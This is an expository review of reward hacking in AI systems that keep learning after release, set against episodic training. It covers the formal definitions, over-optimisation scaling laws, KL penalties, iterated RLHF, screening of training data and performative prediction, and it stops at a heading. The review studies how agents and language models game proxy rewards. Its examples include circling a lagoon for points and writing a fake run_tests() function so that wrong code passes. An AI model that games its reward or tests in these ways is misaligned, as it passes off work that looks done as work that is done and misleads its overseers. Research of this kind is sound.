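# Reward hacking in systems that keep learning after release, compared with episodic training

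## What reward hacking is, and what changes when a released system keeps learning

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its measured reward in a way that doesn't serve the purpose its designers chose that reward for. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that rates them, and adjusts itself to make higher rewards more likely. Researchers have mostly studied the problem in training that ends before release. But some products, including recommendation feeds, ride-hailing platforms and coding assistants, keep learning from users' reactions after release, and reward hacking can develop slowly in them.

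A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick its actions or outputs. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and learning means changing the network's numerical weights. The true objective is what the designers want. They can seldom measure it in full, or in time, so they train on a proxy reward, such as clicks, thumbs-up or passed tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the proxies for language models to a few sources: a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, a second AI system acting as judge, or an automatic checker such as a unit test. Each reduces many qualities to a single score, so very different answers can score the same. For example, a weak checker may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

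OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes the classic example of reward hacking, an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well the agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its laps to catch them as they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent more than human players, despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way round the track. The score was a proxy for the true objective, a good finish, and the agent's policy of circling the lagoon served only the score.

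### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the value of a policy $\pi$: the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting for somewhat less. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

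$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot and three rooms, each worth one point to the owner when clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on it while being worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable. It gives 1 point for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, even though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

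Safe proxies are rare. Suppose a system can choose among all stochastic policies, meaning policies that pick actions at random with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that every pair of rewards is then hackable, unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies identically. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum over how often it takes each action in each situation, so each reward defines a direction in the space of possible behaviour. If the two directions differ, some small change in behaviour increases one reward and decreases the other. Limiting the system to a finite list of policies makes some of these pairs unhackable.

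Hackability doesn't determine whether the policy a system actually learns does well or badly, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more demanding test, under which optimisation counts as reward hacking when it ends with less true reward than a base policy already earned. In its traffic example, the true reward is a shorter total commuting time and the base policy is typical human driving. For a model that engineers train once, the version they started from is an obvious base. A product that has updated itself for a year may have had hundreds of earlier versions, and today's version may earn as much true reward as yesterday's but less than last January's. Whether its learning counts as reward hacking can therefore depend on which earlier version is used as the base.

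### Training in episodes

An episode is one self-contained attempt at a task. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which an episode starts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution and lasts at most $H$ steps, and value is the expected sum of rewards over those steps.

In episodic training, each episode begins by resetting the environment to a start state. The policy acts until the episode ends, the software adds up the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. This cycle often repeats millions of times. Engineers then pick a saved version of the weights, called a checkpoint, test it, and release it with the weights frozen. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, cite the agent that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo.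 It learned entirely in simulation and then raced as a fixed controller.

Large AI companies do something similar with chat models, on a longer cycle. They collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and deploy it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the model does not learn while users talk to it, so a government tester can examine the same version that the public will get.

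Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) write in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that resets in episodic training let a learner sample repeatedly from controlled conditions. Resets can also replenish resources, undo changes to the environment and rescue the agent from bad states. Each new race in CoastRunners, for example, starts with an intact boat and a full set of targets, whatever happened in the last one. It also matters when training stops. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which proxy and true reward rose together until the true reward collapsed and the proxy kept rising. Engineers can keep the damage inside the laboratory by stopping before the collapse, or by discovering it in testing and discarding the checkpoint.

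### Learning after release

A writing assistant that learns from its users goes through a different cycle. The current version offers suggestions, and software on the users' devices logs whether they accept a suggestion, delete it, rephrase the request, press a thumbs-up button or close the window. Another program converts the logs into a reward using human-written rules. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights, the team may run some tests, and the new version goes out to the same users, whose reactions become the next batch of data. At the company behind the code editor Cursor, the cycle takes about five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

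This cycle does not reset users' habits, so a user who has learned to distrust the assistant, or to rely on it, brings that habit to the next version.

The usual mathematics of reinforcement learning handles this badly. It describes the world by its current state, in a model called a Markov decision process, and commonly assumes that the agent can get back to states it has left. Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, propose to work with a history process instead. A history is the whole sequence of actions and observations so far, $h = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_n, o_n)$. The environment is a function $e(h, a)$ that takes the history and the agent's next action and returns a probability for each possible observation. The agent has a learning rule, which maps the history to the policy it will use next. Once $h$ has happened, the agent in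 effect faces a new environment,

$$e_h(h', a) = e(h \cdot h', a),$$

where the dot joins two histories end to end. Histories only grow longer, so no past situation can recur exactly. The assistant may get Monday's question again on Tuesday, but from a person who has already read Monday's answer.

When a system can be reset, a tester can run one frozen policy many times and average the independent scores. For a system that is never reset, Bowling and Elelimy treat everything that has happened as training and everything still to come as the test. They would judge an agent by its regret, which is how much better it would have done in the situations it actually met if it had changed its policy in some systematic way. They deliberately leave out how that change would have affected which situations arose, because nobody can observe that. This omission is serious for reward hacking, because a feed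 that has changed its audience for the worse can still score well on this measure if it is well adapted to the audience as it now is.

### Problems whose best agents never stop learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) builds on the same idea of histories. It defines a problem as continual reinforcement learning if the best agents for that problem never stop learning. Stopping is defined relative to a fixed set of policies, such as every possible setting of the weights in a given network. The paper treats any agent as switching among these policies as experience comes in. An agent stops learning if, after some history, it behaves like a single one of these policies from then on.

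Abel and colleagues give the example of a world with several hidden tasks, each with its own best policy. At every step, there is a 0.001 chance that the active task changes without notice, so any agent that settles on one policy will be wrong after the next switch. In an experiment with ten such tasks, a learner that kept its updates at a constant size did better on average than one whose updates shrank to zero. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that whether a problem counts as continual depends on the chosen set of policies.

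Abel and colleagues judge which agents are "best" by the reward they receive. If that reward is a proxy, the best agents are the ones that never stop finding ways to raise the proxy.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue from this theory that a released system should keep learning if it cannot reach an optimal policy but still receives a reward signal. Their reason is that the world will change around any fixed policy, partly because of the policy's own actions. They limit the argument to signals that designers can trust, among which they count click-through rates and acceptance of suggestions. Both are proxies, however, and may not stay reliable under years of optimisation.

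Researchers also use "continual reinforcement learning" more narrowly, for agents that learn a series of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. Pan and colleagues' survey covers this kind of learning. For a released product, continual learning means updating the system from its own use, with no planned end.

### What continued learning changes

The most obvious difference from episodic training is that learning has no fixed end point. Optimization can keep exploiting any gap between the proxy and the true objective for as long as the product runs, and there is no final checkpoint to approve.

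A released learner also shapes its own data. Meinert and colleagues point out that the current policy determines which outcomes and learning signals the agent encounters, so a failure can cut off the evidence that would have corrected it. For example, a feed that stops showing long articles soon has no recent record of who would have read them. The theory of performative prediction, which deals with predictions that change what they predict, partly addresses this problem.

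The way the reward reaches the model also changes. CoastRunners computed its score by a fixed rule, while a product's reward depends on what people click, what the logging code records and how a pipeline turns those records into numbers. Jackson and colleagues, who run such a system, describe every point where these steps connect as something the model can learn to exploit.

Finally, effects outlast the update that produced them. Behdin and colleagues discuss the ride-hailing company Lyft, where each match moves a driver across the city and so changes which matches are possible next. Engineers can reload last week's weights, but they can't return drivers to where they were last week or restore the opinions people held then.

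### Four kinds of loop

Released systems learn from use in several ways, and the opportunities for reward hacking differ with the mechanism. Periodic retraining is the slowest. A team gathers weeks or months of logs, trains a new version offline and replaces the old one. Behdin and colleagues describe the resulting performance as a sawtooth that falls while the weights stay fixed and jumps at each retraining. The team has time to look at the data between versions, though it may not do so.

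With near-continuous updating, as at Cursor, the same steps take only hours. Software performs most of them, and the data come from the version being trained or one only slightly older.

A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one option, sees only that option's reward, and updates. A contextual bandit first looks at information about the situation, such as the time of day or a user's past purchases. Gazi and colleagues describe the contextual bandit as an episode of length one, because in the model an action does not affect the next situation. In practice, one choice may well affect how users respond to the next, but the algorithm does not account for this.

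An agent can also learn through memory, without any change to its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave a frozen language model a store of notes and had it serve simulated bank customers. After each conversation, the agent was told only whether it had been right or wrong, and it wrote a short rule for later use. Its success rate reached 1.6 times that of an agent with the same policy documents but no memory. All three work for the company that makes the memory system, but the mechanism is simple. A safety check that examines only weights would miss this kind of learning. Models with frozen weights can also hack rewards. *COBALT* (2026), a paper on code-writing models, describes reward hacking as mostly a training-time problem, but it found that recent models exploited faulty feedback with no update to their parameters.

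These loops are not sharply separated. Many systems called "continual" are sequences of batch updates. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate learning rule but object that people, rather than the agent, usually decide when and how it happens. Gazi and colleagues add that the phases overlap in practice, with analysts working on one batch of data while the deployed algorithm learns from the next.

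Episodic and continuing problems also overlap mathematically. In a continuing problem, designers usually discount future reward by a factor $\gamma$ per step. This is equivalent to an episode that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, so its average length is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent in effect looks about 100 steps ahead, even if the task never ends.

Meinert and colleagues sensibly suggest that a boundary matters if the system depends on its signal, or if the reset that comes with it restores an earlier state, permits repeated sampling or erases the consequences of past actions. A new checkpoint every five hours gives engineers a series of runs, each with its own data and tests, but it doesn't reset the users. Their reactions, which earlier versions have already influenced, supply the next reward.

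## Optimisation with and without an end point

Researchers use the term over-optimisation for cases where the true reward rises with the proxy at first and then falls, as in the experiments that Skalse and colleagues describe. A training run with a planned end can stop near the peak, but a product that keeps updating against the same proxy will eventually pass it unless something limits the optimisation.

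Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised model scores better on the proxy even on new examples, so testing it with the same proxy won't reveal the problem. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the chatbot extremely flattering.

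### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the pattern in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

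To measure how far the language model had moved, they used the KL divergence between its current version $\pi$ and its starting version $\pi_0$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

The KL divergence between the old and new versions of the model is zero when they behave identically, and it grows as the new version favours answers that the old one rarely gave. It behaves like a squared distance, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" uses its square root, $d$.

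They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the weights. The gold reward, counted from zero at the start, followed a different curve for each:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Roughly, $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ how quickly damage builds up. Each method has its own fitted values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

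Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more preference data reduced the damage from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the logarithmic curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In all of Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold reward was a model's score. They acknowledge that their setting leaves out the gap between what people want and what they label as better, so a real product could start to get worse sooner than its curve suggests.

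### Holding back a run that will end

A common precaution in episodic training is a KL penalty. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the training software replaces the proxy reward with

$$r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ serves as the reference model and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments the penalty worked much like stopping early. The model ended up closer to its start, but its gold reward at any given distance was no better. They caution that this result may depend on their settings.

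Stopping early requires a score that training doesn't optimise. Lambert describes an experiment in which Bai and colleagues (2022) split their preference data in half and fitted a training reward model to one half and a test reward model to the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the training reward model no longer carried over to the test reward model. Without such a check, a run can appear to be improving for a long time. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on small budgets, Verma (2026) reports a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. A final test on held-out tasks gives engineers one more chance to reject the checkpoint.

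How far a run can safely go depends on how much the proxy has learned about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model this as choosing among answers of unknown quality using $M$ pairwise comparisons and a KL budget $K$. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among answers and $p$ is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. Raising $K$ well beyond $\log(pM)$ therefore brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation.

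They tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 percent for $\sqrt{M}$. Because $\log M$ explained 99.0 percent, the evidence for a logarithm is stronger than the evidence for taking its square root.

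Because the growth is logarithmic, ten times as much feedback extends the safe KL budget by only about 2.3, so developers can't rely on accumulating feedback to justify moving a product ever further from its starting point. The proof assumes that whoever chose the pairs for comparison didn't know which answers were good. That assumption fails when a product collects feedback on answers it has already optimised, a case Aouad and colleagues leave to future work.

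### Predicting when hacking takes over

Another approach is to predict, before training, how long a run can go. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) define the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks. They recorded 325 runs under 33 training recipes, with models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters solving programming problems. In most runs the loophole was a function called `run_tests()`, which the prompt mentioned but didn't show. The model could write its own version and pass it with a wrong solution.

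A model that hacked more often before training didn't necessarily reach onset sooner. More attempts per problem led to earlier onset, probably because the model had more chances to find a hack that training could then reinforce. Starting with the easy problems also led to earlier onset. Deng and colleagues suggest this is because the hard problems are then grouped at the end, where hacks have few correct solutions to compete with.

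SimHack, the researchers' simulator, tracks the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will produce a correct solution, a hack or something else. From a few recorded runs, it estimates how each batch of attempts changes these probabilities, including how a hack rewarded on one problem spreads to others. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict eight untried recipes for the larger one. Its predictions of median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average, compared with 23.5 percent for estimates from five real runs of each recipe. Both errors were zero for one recipe, probably because its runs never reached onset and all counted as ending at the last step, so both averages are slightly too low.

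Deng and colleagues then used the simulator to choose four new orderings of the problems. In real training, onset came 96.6 percent later on average with these orderings than with four standard ones.

Nearly doubling the time before reward hacking starts is very useful if training ends before then, but in a product that never stops learning, it may only postpone the problem. SimHack also requires the set of problems and their order in advance, and these can't be known for future user requests.

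### Adding up small updates

The best-of-$n$ curve shows how small updates accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, so that the true gain is $d(1 - 0.1d)$. The gain peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$ and falls to zero at $d = 10$. Suppose also that a product updates itself repeatedly against the same proxy, and that each update moves it one unit from the previous checkpoint.

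If every update goes in the same direction, the distances add up. The first update raises the true gain by 0.9 and the fifth by 0.1. The sixth lowers it by 0.1 and the tenth by 0.9, which brings the gain back to zero. All ten updates are the same size, so an engineer who looks only at size can't tell the helpful ones from the harmful ones.

If the updates go in unrelated directions, they combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, and the distance after $t$ updates is only $\sqrt{t}$. The product then reaches the peak after 25 updates and has lost the whole gain after about 100.

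| Updates | Distance, same direction | True gain | Distance, unrelated directions | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 25 | past the zero point | negative | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | past the zero point | negative | 10 | 0 |

A real product probably falls between these two cases, because random variation in each batch of feedback sends updates in different directions, while a constant flaw in the proxy pushes them all the same way. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as in the same-direction case.

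The example shows only how distance accumulates, and its numbers don't transfer to real systems. Best-of-$n$ sampling never accumulates distance, because it doesn't change the model's weights. Repeated reinforcement learning would follow the logarithmic curve, which with the same two constants wouldn't peak until a distance of about 8,100. Because KL divergence isn't a true distance, steps combine in these ways only when they are small.

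KL divergence does not measure harm. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes raise it without affecting either reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially. The example also holds the proxy and the users fixed, but a product that learns from live feedback may change both.

### Fixed and moving reference models

If a team limits each update to a distance $\varepsilon$ from the last checkpoint, the model can be as far as $t\varepsilon$ from where it began after $t$ updates. A limit on the distance from a fixed reference model does not grow with the number of updates. Monitoring that compares each checkpoint only with the one before can likewise miss a large change that builds up over many small updates.

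PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Gao and colleagues used, already discourages large moves from a recent version of the policy. They found that this slowed the policy's overall movement and seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the initial policy, though they didn't know why. Discouraging large moves from a recent version can therefore help, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total.

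*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) describes the resulting problem in diffusion models, which are often used to generate images. Its training method compares the model with an "old" version that changes along with it, so the model can drift away from its original training and into regions where the reward model is easy to exploit. The paper adds a penalty for drifting from the original model, but notes that a strong penalty slows learning.

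A fixed reference can also block real improvement. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) argues that a static reference forces a choice between stability and the best attainable policy. It proposes a constraint that tightens when outputs get worse and loosens when they improve. In its dialogue and code tests, models earned much higher rewards and stayed stable even after moving far from the reference. Over a longer deployment, though, the usefulness of such a constraint depends on how accurately it identifies which outputs have improved.

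Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards. In their own summarisation experiments, periodically resetting the reference model to the current model improved results. They argue that resets lead training towards flat regions of the proxy, where small changes in behaviour barely affect the score and the proxy tends to be more accurate. Penalising steep regions directly worked better still, but they don't show that this keeps a model out of flat regions where the proxy is wrong. These training runs had an end, so they don't establish whether a product could safely reset its reference every week for years.

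A penalty may also fail to separate hacks from improvements. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) used four small grid worlds to test whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a frozen safe policy and a hacking one. In one world, an agent earns a point per step for each diamond in a goal area and loses a point for each rock, until it finds a switch that makes the observed reward for each rock +10. No penalty strength worked there in any of ten runs, with any variant they tried. In another world, a suitable strength existed in 40 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the variant. The good policy may lie too far from the safe one for a penalty on distance to favour it.

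### Refreshing the reward model

A team can update the proxy between rounds of optimisation instead of limiting how far the policy moves. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the team collects new preferences on the latest model's answers, retrains the reward model and optimises the policy again.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much this could help. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, adding up the rounds gives

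$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

The rounds therefore add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold reward. The calculation assumes that distances add up and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from round to round. Gao and colleagues had not tested the calculation, and they expected it to fail once the rounds became too short.

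Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF, in most cases with eight random seeds. They trained a language model of 410 million parameters against proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, with a gold reward model of 7 billion in place of human labellers. After one round, the policy's gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the initial policy passed about 200, but after four rounds the score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained with every method they tried.

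Training the reward model on the preferences from every round worked better than using only the newest preferences or a constant-size sample from all rounds. However, training on all the preferences takes more compute with every round.

The safest approach was to start each round from the original model, before any reinforcement learning, and optimise it against the improved reward model. When training continued from the last policy instead, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. With the same mix of preference data, restarting from the original model improved results every round. Starting from a blend of earlier weights improved results steadily on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

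Gao and colleagues' formula describes a policy that starts each round from where the last one ended, the arrangement that did worst here. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the policy's answers becoming less varied after long optimisation.

This small, simulated study suggests that a company retraining a product should keep its old preference data and consider starting each round from the original model. Restarting limits how much the policy can build on earlier progress, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge. Their gold model scored answers the same way in all four rounds, whereas people may approve of different things after using a product for a year.

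### Screening each new experience

Opryshko and colleagues' method, modification-considering value learning, checks experience before the agent learns from it. Each experience, or transition, records a situation, an action, the reward and the next situation. When a new transition's reward differs noticeably from what the agent's reward model predicted, the software makes two copies of the agent. One trains for a while on the existing data, and the other on the same data plus the new transition.

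The software then runs both resulting policies in the environment or a model of it and scores them with the agent's current value estimate, which stays fixed during the comparison. If adding the transition lowers the score, the software discards the transition. The agent needs some hack-free data at the start so that its estimate reflects the intended task.

The researchers tested the screening method in the four grid worlds and in three simulated robot tasks with added loopholes, using ten seeds each. In one robot task, an arm could earn a bonus of 50 by holding still in one spot instead of reaching for its target. Ordinary learners exploited the loopholes, while agents with the screening method performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

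They also tried the simplest alternative, freezing the policy after its initial training. This avoids hacks by stopping learning, but the frozen policy did substantially worse in the robot tasks. Freezing only the reward model, while the policy went on learning without any screening, matched training on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In one of the other two, nine of ten runs ended below the worst run trained on the true reward. A fixed reward model may therefore be enough when it is accurate, but the agent will exploit its errors when it isn't.

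Checking the policy before and after each training step didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one step barely changes behaviour. By the time behaviour changes, the agent's estimate of value already favours the hack. The grid-world experiments typically used a lookahead of 5,000 training steps instead. In the robot tasks, the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

The method guarantees that if the estimate of value is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, accepting a transition can't reduce the true return by more than $2\epsilon$ compared with leaving it out. But this limit applies to each decision separately, so thousands of accepted transitions could each stay within it and still add up to a large loss.

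The screening also fails if the agent's estimate already values the wrong thing. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, where a reward model that has learned to value hitting targets would let the boat keep circling. In one grid world, a bucket made every tile look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only when the researchers supplied a model of the world that the bucket couldn't distort. For a released assistant, the equivalent would be an accurate model of how its users will respond, which is much harder to build.

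The experiments also relied on resets, which a company can't apply to its users. The software restarted the environment after rejecting a transition because the method sometimes missed a second hack later in the same episode.

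## How a deployed model changes the data it is retrained on

A prediction can change the thing it predicts. If a video platform's model predicts that a visitor will like a clip, the platform displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a route is clear switch to it and fill it up. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that this effect made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, because at least one forecast then equals the outcome it causes.

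Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into machine learning in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Their theory suits products that keep learning, because each version helps produce the next version's training data.

### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $z$ one data point, such as a user's history and what the user did next. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ is a penalty for predicting $z$ badly, so it works like a proxy reward with the sign reversed. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that appears after a company deploys the model $\theta$. Ordinary machine learning assumes this distribution is the same for every model.

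A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it induces:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(z;\theta).$$

Companies usually can't minimise this directly, because they see $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ only for models they have deployed. Instead, they retrain on the latest data. Perdomo and colleagues call the idealised version of this repeated risk minimisation. In round $t$, the company deploys the model $\theta_t$ and observes the data $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. It then chooses the next model, $\theta_{t+1}$, to minimise the average loss on those data.

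A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it would induce. A stable model can differ from an optimal one.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

Perdomo and colleagues imagine a biased coin with a visible feature $X$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. The model forecasts a probability of heads of $\tfrac12 + \theta X$, and the true probability is

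$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X.$$

Here $\mu$ is the coin's own bias and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of its response to the forecast. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where heads is 1 and tails is 0.

With $\mu = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and equal numbers of both kinds of coin, the best fit to data from the model $\theta_t$ is $\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t$. If $\theta$ starts at zero, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and $\theta$ settles at $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. The optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.333.

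| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads when $X=1$ | True chance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 50% | 70% | 0.2500 |
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right, while the optimal model's are exaggerated. The optimal model still has the lower loss because its exaggeration pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes the coin easier to predict. This lowers the loss by more than the error in the forecast raises it.

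### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model under three conditions, each with its own constant.

The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data change when the model changes. The data induced by two models can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ times the distance between the models' parameters. In the theorem, the difference between two sets of data is their earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other.

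The smoothness $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the loss, so the loss rises at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$ on both sides of its lowest point. High curvature limits how far the best model moves when the data shift.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, then

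$$\|\theta_t - \theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^t \|\theta_0 - \theta_{\text{stable}}\|.$$

Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most $\varepsilon$, which moves the best model for that data by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining changes the model less than the last. In the coin example, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the ratio equals $\varepsilon$, which is 0.2. Over three rounds, the distance to the stable model falls from 0.25 to 0.05, then 0.01, then 0.002.

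The ratio also limits the total movement across updates, which is at most the size of the first update divided by $1 - \varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With a ratio of 0.2, the total is at most 1.25 times the first update, but with a ratio of 0.99 it can be 100 times as large, even though no single update is larger than the first.

If any one of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. Suppose the loss is $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1, and the outcome $y$ equals $\varepsilon\theta$. This loss is linear in $\theta$, so it has no curvature. If $\theta$ is positive, the outcome is positive, and the loss is lowest at $\theta = -1$. Deploying that model makes the outcome negative, and the loss is then lowest at $\theta = 1$. Retraining therefore alternates between $-1$ and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

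A second theorem limits the distance between any stable model and any optimal one:

$$\|\theta_{\text{optimal}} - \theta_{\text{stable}}\| \le \frac{2L_z\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

The constant $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For the coin, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1, $L_z$ is 2 and the limit on the distance is 0.4, while the true distance is about 0.083.

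The limit can be too loose to be useful. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case that meets all the conditions of the convergence theorem, yet the stable model is the worst model of all. The outcome is $z = \varepsilon\theta$ and the loss is $-\beta\theta z + \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\theta^2$. With $\beta = \gamma = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.75$ and $\theta$ between $-10$ and $10$, the performative risk is $-0.25\,\theta^2$, which is lowest at $\theta = \pm 10$. But each retraining multiplies $\theta$ by 0.75, moving it towards the stable model at $\theta = 0$. A company that starts at $\theta = 8$ has a loss of $-16$. On its current data, a refit to $\theta = 6$ appears to lower the loss to $-18$. After deployment the loss is $-9$, and further retraining raises it towards zero, the highest possible value.

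### Mixtures of models

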